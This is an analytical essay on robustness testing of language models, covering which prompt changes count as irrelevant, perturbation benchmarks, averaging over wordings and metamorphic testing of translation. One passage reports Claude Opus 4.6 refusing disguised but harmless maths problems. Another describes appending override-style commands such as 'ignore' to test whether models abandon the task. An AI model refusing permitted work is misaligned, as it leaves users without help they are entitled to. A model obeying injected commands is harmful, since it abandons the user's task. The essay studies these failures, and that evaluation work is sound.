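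The floor cannot rule out a coarser kind of template. A model with one stock list for cases of betrayal and another for cases of unfairness would give different lists for unrelated cases and the same list when distracting details were added. To catch this, a tester would have to change a single morally important fact, such as whether the friend had agreed to the loan, and see whether the list changed accordingly. The other half of the study depends on the added details being morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check that judgement on a sample of 30 cases, and the two agreed almost completely.

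## Deciding which changes are irrelevant

Kilov and colleagues had to ask experts whether the details they added to moral cases were irrelevant. Arithmetic requires the same kind of judgement, because nothing in a text marks which of its parts matter to a task. Rewriting "What is 23 + 34?" as "Add thirty-four to twenty-three" replaces most of the characters but keeps the query the same, while changing 23 to 24 replaces only one character and produces a different query.

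A measure of how much two texts differ therefore can't decide whether a change is irrelevant. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) rates the size of a change as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Changing 23 to 24 scores 1 − 30/32, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Golsefid sensibly uses the measure only to grade the severity of changes, and checks their effect on meaning separately.

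The same edit can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. Replacing "colour" with "color" should not affect the answer to a sum, but it should affect a guess at the writer's nationality. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) therefore define irrelevance relative to the task, calling a change "semantics-preserving" if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it.

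This definition leaves out difficulty. "What is XXIII + XXXIV?" still has the answer 57, but a child who adds well may get it wrong. If a model answers 57 to the plain question and 56 to the Roman-numeral one, the tester can't tell whether it was never adding or only misread a numeral. A good irrelevant change therefore preserves both the query and its difficulty. The usual candidates do so in many tasks but not all.

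| Kind of change | Harmless example | Example that alters the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "Find the sum of 23 and 34" | "Half as many again" becomes "half as many" |
| Renaming | Anna's 23 apples become Ben's | "Which is further north, Oslo or Rome?" gets two invented cities |
| Reformatting | A blank line before the question | Shuffled answer options, one of which is "both A and B" |
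| Typos | "Waht is 23 + 34?" | "What is 32 + 34?" |
| Added distractors | "It was raining" | "Three of the apples are rotten", in a question about how many Anna can sell |

### Too much invariance

Defining irrelevance by the size of a change caused problems in computer vision. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. A common defence was to train the network f so that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original x by more than a fixed amount ε. This training in effect treats every such change as irrelevant.

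Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found small changes to handwritten digits that made human labellers see a different digit. The defended networks had been trained to ignore changes of that size, so they kept the old label, which was now wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already described the general fault in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They could change the content that determined an image's class without changing the network's internal activations.

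Language models can show a similar fault. Golsefid made school-level word problems unanswerable in several ways and gave them to four models, among them o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models flagged 92–95% of the problems that lacked essential information. But three of the four flagged only 7–8% of the problems with an impossible premise, and otherwise did the arithmetic as if the premise were possible. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still flagged missing information under the same prompt.

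### New numbers and new names

In the best-known experiment with altered word problems, GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that accuracy was up to 15% lower on the new versions and fell by up to 65% when the problems included an added clause that looked important but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time matched patterns instead of reasoning.

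Changing a name in such a problem is normally an irrelevant change in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so the model's answer should stay the same. Changing the numbers is a relevant change because it changes the right answer, so only the model's success rate should stay the same. If a(q) is the right answer to query q, the test for an irrelevant change is whether f(q, w′) = f(q, w), and the test for new numbers is whether f(q′, w) = a(q′) about as often as f(q, w) = a(q).

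These two kinds of invariance are easy to confuse because both are called robustness. The output of a machine that always answers 57 is perfectly stable, while a machine that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin has a perfectly stable success rate. A tester can check whether an output is stable without knowing the right answer, but needs an answer key to measure a success rate. The success rate may also change for good reasons, such as when one sum requires a carry (27 + 38) and another does not (23 + 34).

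Kutakh repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. The 1.3-point drop was the net result of 18 problems going from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Kutakh also had the model write Python programs to solve the problems, either all at once (97.2% and 95.5%) or one step at a time (96.4% and 95.0%). The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

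The 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so one ambiguous problem can have a large effect on the results. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as many corns, and buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 40 fewer than he bought (20 corns), 40 fewer than he had (0) or 40 fewer than he has now (60). Changing the numbers can make one reading absurd and another more natural, so the problem can become easier or harder even though its structure is the same. Both program-writing methods failed on 9 of the 11 altered versions, while plain reasoning failed on 2.

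The answer key can also be wrong. In another problem, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and plants that grow 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 plants and buys the rest at $6 each. Haiku usually answered $162 with every method, but the key gives $342. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but also proposes trying such problems on people in case the dataset is at fault. The arithmetic supports the model's answer. If each plant takes up 2.5 feet including its gap, 44 plants fit, and the 27 that Pat lacks cost $162. Getting $342 requires ignoring the width of the plants and dividing 111 by 1.5.

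In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote twelve questions about each, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the new documents coherent. Events had to stay in order, and if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Ten invented versions of each article gave 12,000 questions. An AI agent drafted the templates and questions, but people had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the annotation took about 200 hours.

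The replacements change the right answer to some questions but not to others. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three of the losses were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% accuracy over all questions.

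Tighidet and colleagues interpret the drop as a bias towards familiar material. Some of it may also come from information that real names carry. An article about Houston need not say that the city is in Texas, so replacing Houston with an invented city would make a question that depends on that fact harder. Consistent with this, the biggest drop for eight of the nine models was on inference questions, which involve no calculation. Replacing only some of the names is a different kind of change, because the document then contradicts what the model knows about the things that still have their real names. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose to about half, and it partly recovered when the rest were replaced as well.

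### Rewording

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes of vocabulary and grammar separately. They had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace words with synonyms in one version of each test and rearrange sentences in another, for example from active to passive. Then they gave all versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by only 1.64. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the drops were closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for rearrangement.

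Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend on surface vocabulary more than on abstract linguistic competence, but one of their examples suggests another explanation. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the version with synonyms, the right answer becomes "Ladder of necessities", and one of the wrong options changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Llama was instructed to keep technical terms, but it replaced them in all four options. A psychology student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new options too. If the question is meant to test knowledge of psychologists' terms, replacing those terms changes what it tests.

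This explanation also fits the finding, which Kostić and colleagues present as surprising, that larger models' scores dropped more on MMLU (the correlation between the logarithm of size and the drop was 0.84). If synonyms spoil a certain share of the questions, a model that knew the answers will lose more points than one that was mostly guessing. With four options, guessing scores about 25%. All 21 models that started clearly above chance lost between 15% and 24% of their score above 25%, and the strongest of them tended to lose a smaller share. By this measure, the larger models were not less robust.

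A comparison with Romanou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B, which both studies tested, lost 0.8 points on average when Romanou and colleagues changed the vocabulary, but 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues did. The benchmarks differ, but a gap that wide suggests that different paraphrasers make quite different changes under the name "lexical paraphrase". Paraphrasing can also make a question easier. Llama-3.1-8B gained about two to three points from GPT-4o's paraphrases, perhaps because they put the questions into more standard language.

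Even careful researchers let through rewordings that change the question itself. Jo and Wilson (2026) print samples of their rewordings in *Position*. One original question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" or "wear", both of which rhyme with it, though this may be only a slip in the printed table. Another original question introduces an invalid argument with the words "Here comes a perfectly valid argument" and asks whether it is valid. The reworded version drops the misleading introduction, which leaves the answer unchanged but probably makes the question easier.

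### Typos and layout

Romanou and colleagues tested many small changes of this kind. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. Before any change, accuracy was 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 74.0% for GPT-5 (with reasoning set to minimum), 66.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B |
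|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| Synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The quotation marks are the clearest case of a model responding to something irrelevant, because every word of the question stays intact. For typos and similar changes, Romanou and colleagues checked whether the questions were still answerable. A language model acting as judge found only five spoiled questions out of 2,400, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 94% of cases. Among the five, splitting words had broken up "greater than", and deleting short words such as "of" or "to" had made the relation between two quantities ambiguous. Five spoiled questions are too few to explain losses of four to nine points. But the judge was asked only whether the questions could still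 be answered, so the check doesn't show that they were as easy as before.

In programming tasks, spelling is part of the content. Romanou and colleagues also applied their changes to HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and scores nearly collapsed when they altered words. In one case, they split words in the prompt and the model copied the splits into its program, which then contained "numbe r" and "i nt" and could not run. Programmers often have to reproduce odd names in a specification exactly, so a typo there is not clearly irrelevant, even if one can blame the model for not repairing the names in this case.

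Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much larger changes to layout. They used 13 methods to disguise problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some reversed the word order, some interleaved two problems letter by letter, and some wrote the text along a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. For nearly all the methods, the prompt explained the rule and told the model to recover the problem before solving it. A program could reverse every disguise, so no information was lost.

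GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the disguised text. The section on failed tests discusses what a refusal shows about a capability. Among the models with public weights, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%. The three commercial models date from early 2026 and are no longer the newest, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that a strong model can solve heavily disguised competition problems.

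For the weaker models, the results are harder to interpret. A model has to decode a disguised problem before solving it, which adds a second task, although Golikov and colleagues say that their disguises keep the level of difficulty constant. Gemini scored 99% when the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when they ran up and down its columns. The mathematics was identical, so the gap must come from the decoding itself or from the extra length and attention it required. Length matters because Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right.

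A purely mechanical change can also destroy information. AIME problems contain formatting codes that begin with a backslash. Reversing the letters can put a backslash in front of a "b", which some software treats as a command to delete the preceding character. Golikov and colleagues inserted spaces to prevent this, since it could have removed part of a formula.

### Added text

A distractor is irrelevant only if it has no bearing on the answer, and people often mention a detail because it matters. Someone who hears that three of Anna's apples are rotten may reasonably subtract them. Unless the wording of the question rules out that reading, a model that does the same may be following a convention of conversation that the tester overlooked.

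Golsefid inserted plausible but unnecessary sentences into the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and had a language model check that they were irrelevant. The effect depended strongly on the model. Golsefid's main score is accuracy weighted by how much of the text has changed. With the added sentences, o4-mini scored 0.97, against an accuracy of 0.98 on the original problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse than on the originals. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, dropped from 0.89 to 0.68. Across all seven kinds of change in the study, the checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 generated items, about one in five. Some checks concerned the size of the change, so not all the rejected items had altered the problem.

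Golsefid also appended instructions that conflicted with the problem, from mild suggestions to commands such as "ignore" and "you must", and counted the original answer as correct. Each of the four models fell below 80% of its normal accuracy at some strength of command. A model that follows such an instruction, like one that outputs 57 whatever the question because it was told to, is no longer solving the problem, so its answer doesn't show whether it can.

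Other problems in the same prompt can affect a model's performance even when they aren't designed to mislead it. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated AIME problems in a row and scored only the last one. Accuracy on it declined for all the models with public weights, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The last problem was unchanged, but the models reached it after pages of their own reasoning, so the background conditions were different.

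### The inputs that a model will meet

Harding and Sharadin's restriction to changes that a model could meet in use excludes many of the stranger disguises, such as writing a mathematics problem around the edge of a rectangle, which users hardly ever do. The restriction also limits how many changes a test should make. By default, Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a twelve-word question would have about six, and few users make that many. When they varied the number of typos for two models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased, so the loss at a realistic rate should be smaller than the loss in the table.

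Changes that are each harmless can also stop being harmless when combined. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by up to about 45 points, far more than either change did alone. With enough typos, the task becomes deciphering the text. There is no sharp cutoff, so the tester has to look at what people write.

Whether a change is irrelevant depends on who the users are. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters wrongly flagged their disguised problems as attempts to get around its rules, since people use odd encodings for that purpose. A tester can leave such inputs out when testing a homework assistant, but they belong in a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, because a determined user may try them.

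Any such restriction also narrows the conclusion. If a model passes an addition test in English, this shows only that it can add when the questions are in English. The model may later be deployed more widely without anyone repeating the test.

### How much rewording rules out memory?

Testers often reword a question to check that the model isn't recalling a stored answer. But the two-sided test doesn't specify how different the new wording has to be, and nobody has a general answer. A system that stores questions with their answers, and looks up the most similar stored question for each new one, would still find the right answer after a light rewording. When Romanou and colleagues converted original and altered questions to vectors, the average similarity between them was 0.96 out of 1, excluding paraphrases. They offer this as evidence that the changes preserved meaning, but it is equally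 a reason to think that a model that had seen the original would still recognise it.

Heavier rewording makes a model less likely to recognise a question, but it is also more likely to alter the question, as the synonyms in MMLU show. Models that are better at understanding paraphrases can also recognise questions after heavier rewording, so an amount that prevented recall in a 2019 model may be too little for a 2026 one.

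Changing a question so that its right answer changes is more effective, because a system that looks up the nearest stored question will return the old answer. GSM-Symbolic used new numbers for this reason, but a model could still have memorised the steps for solving a template. It is debatable whether that should count against the model, since schoolchildren also learn procedures by heart and apply them. GSM-Symbolic was also public before Haiku 4.5's training data ended in February 2025, so Kutakh warns that the altered problems may have been in that data. Tighidet and colleagues can avoid this by generating fresh documents from their templates.

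Tighidet and colleagues also looked for direct signs of recall by checking whether a model's wrong answer about an invented document was the true fact from the original article. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions, and in 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that the models do not fail mainly by copying remembered answers. That seems right for the invented documents, but the result is weak evidence about the original ones, because replacing all the names also removes whatever would have prompted the memory. For example, a model might recall a date when it reads "Apollo" but not when an invented name takes its place. A sharper test would keep the famous names and change only the fact in question, though the document would then contradict what the model learned in training.

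### Averaging over wordings

If no single wording is neutral, a tester can try many and take the average. Jo and Wilson examine what this assumes. They start from classical test theory, a model from educational testing in which a score is the sum of a person's true score and random error. For AI systems they add terms for influences that are not random:

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i.

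Here φ_i is the model's observed score on question i, and θ_i is its true capability on that question. The term s(x_i) is the effect of the wording x_i, r(h) is the effect of settings such as the temperature, g(c) is the effect of the context, and ε_i is random error with mean zero. With the settings and context fixed, the equation reduces to φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i.

Averaging over wordings recovers θ_i only if their effects cancel out. Jo and Wilson state this as an assumption. If P_i is the distribution of natural ways to phrase question i, then

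E[s(x_i)] = 0 for x_i drawn from P_i.

An ordinary benchmark has one wording per question, so it can't show how much the wording affects the score. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of repeated runs. Its capability on the question may be 70% if the wording is neutral, 85% if the wording lowers the score by 15 points, or 55% if the wording raises it by 15. More runs reduce only the random error. More questions don't help either, because each has its own unknown wording effect, s(x_i). The same people usually write all the questions in a benchmark, in much the same style, so there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

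With many wordings of each question, the average score approaches θ_i + δ_i, where δ_i is the average effect of the wordings the tester used. Jo and Wilson argue that δ_i shrinks if these wordings resemble natural ones more closely than the benchmark's own wording does. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but a closer resemblance only limits how large the bias can be and doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. Suppose people phrase a question in three equally common ways. One raises the model's score by 30 points, one lowers it by 30 and one has no effect. A benchmark that uses only the third wording has no bias, although it ignores two thirds of what people write. A tester who uses the first wording half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time is much closer to natural usage, but overestimates the model's score by 7.5 points.

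In practice, the effects are large enough to matter. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question, and compared the score on the original wording with the average over the rewordings. The two differed by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the rhyming task, Llama-3.2-3B scored lower on the original wording than on the average rewording, while Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-4B scored higher. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, most gaps were between 0 and 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat larger on a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

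Romanou and colleagues also measured how much the wording matters relative to the questions. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let D stand for the question and P for the version of its wording. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part of the variance is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. For example, if two models each get half of all answers right, one that succeeds on the same half of the questions in every version has all of its variance in the first part, while one that succeeds on each question in half of its versions has all of it in the second. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5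 and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and so could not separate that effect from chance. The measure also counts only whether an answer is correct, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another counts as stable.

The gaps and variances can't confirm that the effects average to zero, because they measure only how wordings differ from each other. If we add 10 points to θ_i and subtract 10 from the effect of every wording, all the predicted scores stay the same, so even unlimited rewordings would not be enough to tell which description is correct. The assumption is best understood as a convention that defines capability as average success over the ways people naturally ask.

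Harding and Sharadin use a different convention, under which success with one favourable wording can be enough for a model to count as capable. Suppose ten wordings are equally common, and a model solves every problem in one of them and none in the other nine. Its capability is 10% on Jo and Wilson's account, but Harding and Sharadin's definition may simply count it as capable. A hospital choosing a model for its staff should want to know its average performance on the questions they will type, while someone testing whether a model can help to make a weapon should care more about the one wording that works.

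## Tasks for which no irrelevant change exists

Rewording, renaming and adding distractors are useful only if some part of the input can change without affecting the task. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test is "relatively coarse-grained" because it needs both relevant and irrelevant changes to the input, and for some capabilities every change is relevant. Their examples are very specific capabilities and those that depend on the meaning of a text, such as translation. They don't work out what the test would show in these cases.

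### Grouping inputs by query

Let Q(x) be the query that an input x contains, and put two inputs in the same group if they contain the same query. "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" belong to one group, and "What is 24 + 34?" belongs to another. An irrelevant change moves from one input to another within a group, and a relevant change moves to a different group. For a model f, the two conditions of the test become

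- f(x′) ≠ f(x) whenever Q(x′) ≠ Q(x), and
- f(x′) = f(x) whenever Q(x′) = Q(x).

If every group has only one member, the only input with the same query as x is x itself, so every model that gives a fixed output for each input meets the second condition. That leaves the first condition, which requires only that different inputs get different outputs.

If a program that translates English sentences into French receives only the sentence, and every change to the sentence is treated as relevant, then the test requires only that different sentences produce different outputs. A machine that prints each sentence backwards, turning "The boat sank" into "knas taob ehT", passes this test and so counts as attempting to translate. A good translator can fail it by translating both "The film was long" and "The movie was long" as "Le film était long".

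An empty condition is not necessarily a fault. The second condition is meant to catch outputs that depend on something other than the query, and if the input contains nothing else, there is nothing to catch. For addition, the condition excludes a machine that prints the whole input backwards, because that output changes when "plus" replaces the sign. But the machine that copies out only the two numbers passes even for addition, so translation only makes it easier to see how weak the first condition is.

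### Copying, counting and constant answers

The table applies the two conditions literally to five tasks. Except in the case of France, every text is a query of its own.

| Task | A model that does it perfectly | A machine that passes without attempting it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence into French | Fails if two sentences share a translation | Prints the sentence backwards |
| Copy a text exactly | Passes | Prints the text backwards |
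| Count the letters in a word | Fails if two words have the same length | Prints the word backwards |
| Name the capital of France (one query, many phrasings) | Passes | Always prints 57 |
| Acknowledge any message with "Received" | Fails after every change | Prints the message backwards |

Counting letters has no irrelevant changes only because the table treats each word as a separate query. If a tester grouped words by length instead, replacing "strawberry" with "blackboard" would be irrelevant, since both have ten letters. More generally, a tester can group inputs by a(x), the right answer for input x, instead of by query. A model then passes both conditions if and only if its output is the right answer in some code, f(x) = h(a(x)), where h never gives the same output for two different answers. A perfect model therefore passes, and so does one that always counts one letter too many, as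 it should, while a machine that prints words backwards fails. Grouping by answer also stops a model that multiplies from passing a test of addition, because 23 + 34 and 24 + 33 have the same sum, but 23 × 34 is 782 and 24 × 33 is 792.

This approach has two drawbacks. Someone has to know which inputs share a right answer, and irregular mistakes no longer count as attempts. For example, a model that counts a double letter once would give 9 for "strawberry" and 10 for "blackboard", though both words have 10 letters. Its answers are clearly attempts to count, but the test would miss this because they differ within a group.

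Naming the capital of France has the opposite structure from translation. All the inputs belong to one group, so there are no relevant changes and any machine meets the first condition trivially. A machine that always prints 57 also meets the second condition, so according to the test it tries to name the capital and fails. Repeating the question helps only to rule out luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability P(q) that a model solves a single query q, with a threshold δ that separates reliable solving from lucky guesses. If a model answers "Paris" in 98 of 100 runs, luck is no longer a credible explanation, but no number of runs can show what did produce the answer.

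The natural remedy is to test a wider capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar items, so no single item can establish or refute it. If the capability is naming capitals in general, replacing France with Italy is a relevant change, and the machine that always prints 57 fails.

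A task whose right output never varies is harder to accommodate. If the task is to reply "Received" to every message, a model that does so is correct, yet the first condition implies that it isn't trying. Grouping messages by right answer doesn't help, because they all fall into one group and any constant output passes. The same problem arises if someone tests a proof checker only on valid proofs, since a machine that always prints "valid" gets a perfect score. The tester can fix that test by adding invalid proofs. Adding messages won't fix the acknowledgement test, but the tester can change the instruction so that the right reply becomes "Noted".

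### Changing the instruction instead of the text

The same can be done for translation, because a chatbot receives an instruction along with the sentence. "Translate into French: The boat sank" can become "Put this into French: The boat sank". The query is the sentence, so rewording the instruction is an irrelevant change even if every change to the sentence is relevant. Harding and Sharadin's own irrelevant change for addition, replacing the plus sign with the word "plus", is much the same. Their remark about translation therefore holds only for changes to the sentence itself, or for programs that take no instructions.

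Rewording a translation instruction is easy, but it rules out few alternatives to translation. A machine that ignores the instruction and prints the sentence backwards gives the same output for every wording. Changing the target language, for example from French to German, is a more effective test because the output should change, and this machine's output doesn't. A machine that passed without translating would have to respond to the target language as well as to the sentence.

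A model that does translate may also fail when the background conditions change. Van Duijn and colleagues note that even a comma in the prompt or a new random seed can alter the output. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success in only some background conditions, so if a model translates after one instruction and starts a conversation about boats after another, the second response is no evidence that it wasn't translating in the first case. Software engineers usually avoid this complication. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, an input is a pair ⟨i, p⟩ of a text i and a prompt p, and the tests change only i so that the outputs remain comparable.

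### Accepting more than one output

A tester can also create irrelevant changes by grouping sentences by meaning, so that a paraphrase stays in the same group. The second condition must then be looser, because two sentences with the same meaning may get different but equally good translations. For example, "The boat sank" might become "Le bateau a coulé", and "The ship went down" might become "Le navire a sombré". If the tester accepts equivalent outputs, a translator passes, but the machine that prints sentences backwards fails because its two outputs have almost nothing in common.

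Translation needs some such leniency in any case. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a paper on translation from the ancient Indian language Pali, stresses that legitimate variation between translations is not noise, since translators interpret a text and write for a particular audience and purpose. At an ordinary sampling temperature, a model may well produce two different but good translations of the same sentence on two runs. The original condition would count the difference against the model even though the input had not changed.

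Deciding which outputs are equivalent is difficult. For free-form answers, the metamorphic study cited above used a small language model to score the similarity of two outputs. It counted them as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4, thresholds chosen by inspecting preliminary results. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program did not count "unknown" and a similar reply with the same meaning as equivalent.

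COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, takes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation, but its score depends mostly on the reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. From German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when they replaced the source, and to 0.43 when they replaced the reference. Over all the language pairs, replacing the reference had more than ten times the effect. If a tester gave COMET a model's first translation as the reference, the score for a second translation would therefore mostly measure how closely it resembled the first, and would depend little on whether either one fitted the source.

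Even a tester who could judge meaning perfectly would have to choose between two versions of the second condition, because acceptable translations of a sentence are not always equivalent to each other. Gain and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which "his" may refer to either man. If the target language forces a choice, one translation may say that the proposal was Ravi's and another that it was Mohan's. Both are acceptable, but they differ in meaning. The first version of the condition requires the new output to be equivalent to the old one, which wrongly fails a model that switches from Ravi to Mohan. The second requires the new output to be an acceptable translation, but then only successful translations can count as attempts, and the definition of capability becomes trivial.

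### Predicting which part of the output changes

Engineers who test translation software have long worked without a single right answer to check against, and some of their methods resemble parts of the two-sided test. The simplest is PatInv, which *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits to Gupta and colleagues. It assumes that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. The tester replaces a word with one of a different meaning, or deletes a meaningful phrase, and reports an error if the translation stays the same. PatInv tests only the first condition, and only for changes of meaning, so a machine that prints sentences backwards would always pass.

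Other methods predict what should stay the same when one part of a sentence changes. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) introduced a method based on the idea that replacing one word with another of the same type should not change the structure of the translation. In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the version with "cute people". With "tall people", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall". A tester can spot the error without knowing the right translation, because the third output has a different structure from the first two.

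The tester then has to define "built differently". Comparing the outputs letter by letter is a poor method, because one changed word can affect its neighbours. For example, "the green book" is "le livre vert" in French, but "the green table" is "la table verte", so one new English word changes all three French ones. He and colleagues therefore also ran a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations between words. If n_t(y) is the number of relations of type t in translation y, the distance between two translations is

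Σ_t |n_t(y) − n_t(y′)|,

and the program reports a pair when this distance exceeds a threshold. On 200 sentences from news articles, 69.5% of the problems that it reported in Google Translate involved a real error, compared with 55% when it compared the raw text.

A year later, the same researchers kept a phrase fixed and changed its surroundings. Their program Purity, described in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020), takes a noun phrase out of a sentence, has the system translate it alone, and counts the words in that translation that are missing from the translation of the full sentence. Microsoft's system translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese correctly, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes's blood becomes bad based on a movie. From the same 200 sentences, Purity found 123 wrong translations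 in Google's system and 142 in Microsoft's. These figures describe the systems as they were in 2019 and 2020.

Both methods predict the output in much more detail than "different" or "the same", but the machine that prints sentences backwards still passes both. If "tall" replaces "smart", only that word changes in its output. If it reverses a phrase and then a sentence containing that phrase, every word of the first output reappears in the second, so Purity measures a distance of zero. By this measure, the machine is more consistent than either commercial translator. This isn't a problem for engineers, who already know that the program is a translator, but it is for anyone deciding whether an output is an attempt to translate.

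The tester could tell the machine from a translator by changing the context of an ambiguous word. In French, the bat in "The bat flew out of the cave" is a "chauve-souris", and the bat in "The bat broke during the match" is a "batte", but a machine that prints sentences backwards gives "tab" for both. Purity can't use such cases, because it relies on a phrase keeping the same translation in different contexts. To make that likely, He and colleagues kept only noun phrases with at least three substantial words, which removes most of the ambiguity that would reveal the difference.

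The main problem with these methods is false alarms. Most of Purity's came from phrases with several correct translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world", for which Chinese has two suitable words. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to reduce both false alarms and missed errors. It links words in the source to the corresponding words in each translation, then compares the meanings of the linked words. In one case that structure-invariant testing missed, replacing "treasure" with "interior" changed the translation of "taking down listing", elsewhere in the sentence, from removing goods from sale to deleting a list. The grammar had hardly changed, so only a comparison of the linked words could reveal the error. The new method raised the F1 score for detecting errors by an average of 29.9% compared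 with five earlier methods.

Links between source words and translated words fit a general definition of a metamorphic relation better than the rule that a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives this general definition as R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, a relation among n inputs and their n outputs together. With n = 2, for example, R can require that "boat" be translated the same way in both sentences.

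A model can pass tests like these and still be wrong. In the metamorphic study of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which covered four tasks other than translation, the outputs satisfied the relation in about 27% of cases even though the first output was incorrect. This makes the tests less useful for finding mistakes, but it suits a definition that has to allow for failed attempts.

### Requiring something of the internal states

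Harding and Sharadin also allow a success criterion to apply to a model's internal processing. For instance, a tester could require that a model translating "The bat flew out of the cave" hold information in its activations about which kind of bat is meant. A model doesn't need that information to print the sentence backwards. This fix works even when the input can't be changed, but the test is then no longer purely behavioural. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and a theory of what it takes for an internal state to represent something.

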